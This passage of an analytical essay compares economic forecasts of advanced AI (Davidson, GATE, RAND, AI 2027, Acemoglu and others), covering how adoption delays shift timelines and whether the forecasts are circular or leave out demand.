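The middle rows are a rough guide, because the equation leaves out most of Davidson's model. They suggest that the first year of delay has the largest effect and that even extreme inertia adds only seven years. Davidson's best-guess date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2044. He gives a similar figure when he compares this with an earlier model's date, attributing about six years of the difference to help from less advanced AI. The dates were estimated in 2023 and may now be much too late, so the size of the shift is more useful.

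His own estimate allows for delays by making takeoff about 30% longer, which would also turn five years into 6.5. But he expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI would therefore hardly change these dates, though its patients would benefit later and it would start paying for AI later.

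Other forecasters have tested slower adoption. International Monetary Fund economists calculated that regulation could reduce AI's productivity gains in Europe by more than 30% if it halved what AI can do in the areas it covers. In Korinek and Suh's model, output eventually doubles about every four years whether full automation takes five years or 20, so a delay postpones fast growth without reducing it. In the 20-year case, wages fall by about 85% even though everyone keeps a job, so buyers would have to be people with income other than wages.

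### Three versions of the circularity objection

People who call these forecasts circular may mean that the reasoning is circular, that the forecasts need investors to be right, or that they leave out demand. Some of these criticisms are much stronger than others.

None of the four forecasts is logically circular. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe Davidson's loop: better AI has more economic impact, which attracts investment, which pays for better AI. The loop isn't circular because each round of spending comes from the existing economy, so this year's chips don't have to be paid for with next year's income. GATE's planner looks ahead when deciding how much to invest but can spend only current output. RAND's economies also invest out of what they produce. Dean's projection of the world's chip supply is based on factories and packaging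 capacity, not on the scenario's later advances, and the developers in his scenario have outside investors as well as customers.

GATE is the forecast most open to the objection that it needs investors to be right. In an optional version, the planner doubts whether AI will ever do every task and so invests more cautiously, but Erdil and colleagues still assume that AI eventually will. The model can therefore represent a planner who is too pessimistic about automation, but not one who spends a trillion dollars on data centres for a technology that stalls halfway.

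AI 2027 is also vulnerable to weak or late demand, because the AI developers in its scenario have to order computing before the customers arrive. Revenue has been higher than Dean expected, which has reduced that risk so far. Davidson and Sytsma assume the investment happens, so nobody in their models loses money and stops. Acemoglu's estimate is the least vulnerable, because firms can make the modest savings it describes without a huge build-out.

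Wachter and Wachter work backward from technology companies' spending to infer how large a productivity boom investors expect. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with the spending. Their method measures what investors believe, which is a reason to take the forecasts seriously but not independent evidence that they are correct.

The complaint that forecasts leave out demand is correct for GATE, Davidson's model and RAND's, and largely correct for AI 2027. Dean counts the developers' customers but doesn't ask what happens to those customers' incomes if AI takes their jobs. The cautious forecasts have the same gap, because Acemoglu's formula also assumes that people buy whatever the economy can produce. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) pointed to the Citrini memo and asked whether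 demand could keep up with explosive production. The reader thought the question would become moot if AIs consumed a growing share of the output themselves.

Leaving out demand doesn't always make a forecast too high. Torsten Slok estimates that AI investment recently added 1.3 percentage points to US growth, before subtracting imports, which is more than the median productivity gain in Cunningham's collection. A construction boom can therefore raise GDP well before AI makes other firms more productive, and growth can fall when the boom ends, even if AI keeps improving. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026), from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, includes a scenario in which such a boom ends and growth falls, and another in which AI raises output but causes mass unemployment.

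For GATE, the omission matters most in the years when workers are losing income and owners haven't yet decided what to buy. Testing this would require a version of GATE that separates workers, owners and firms, and in which prices respond when goods don't sell. Erdil and colleagues list adding markets, wages and interest rates among their next steps.
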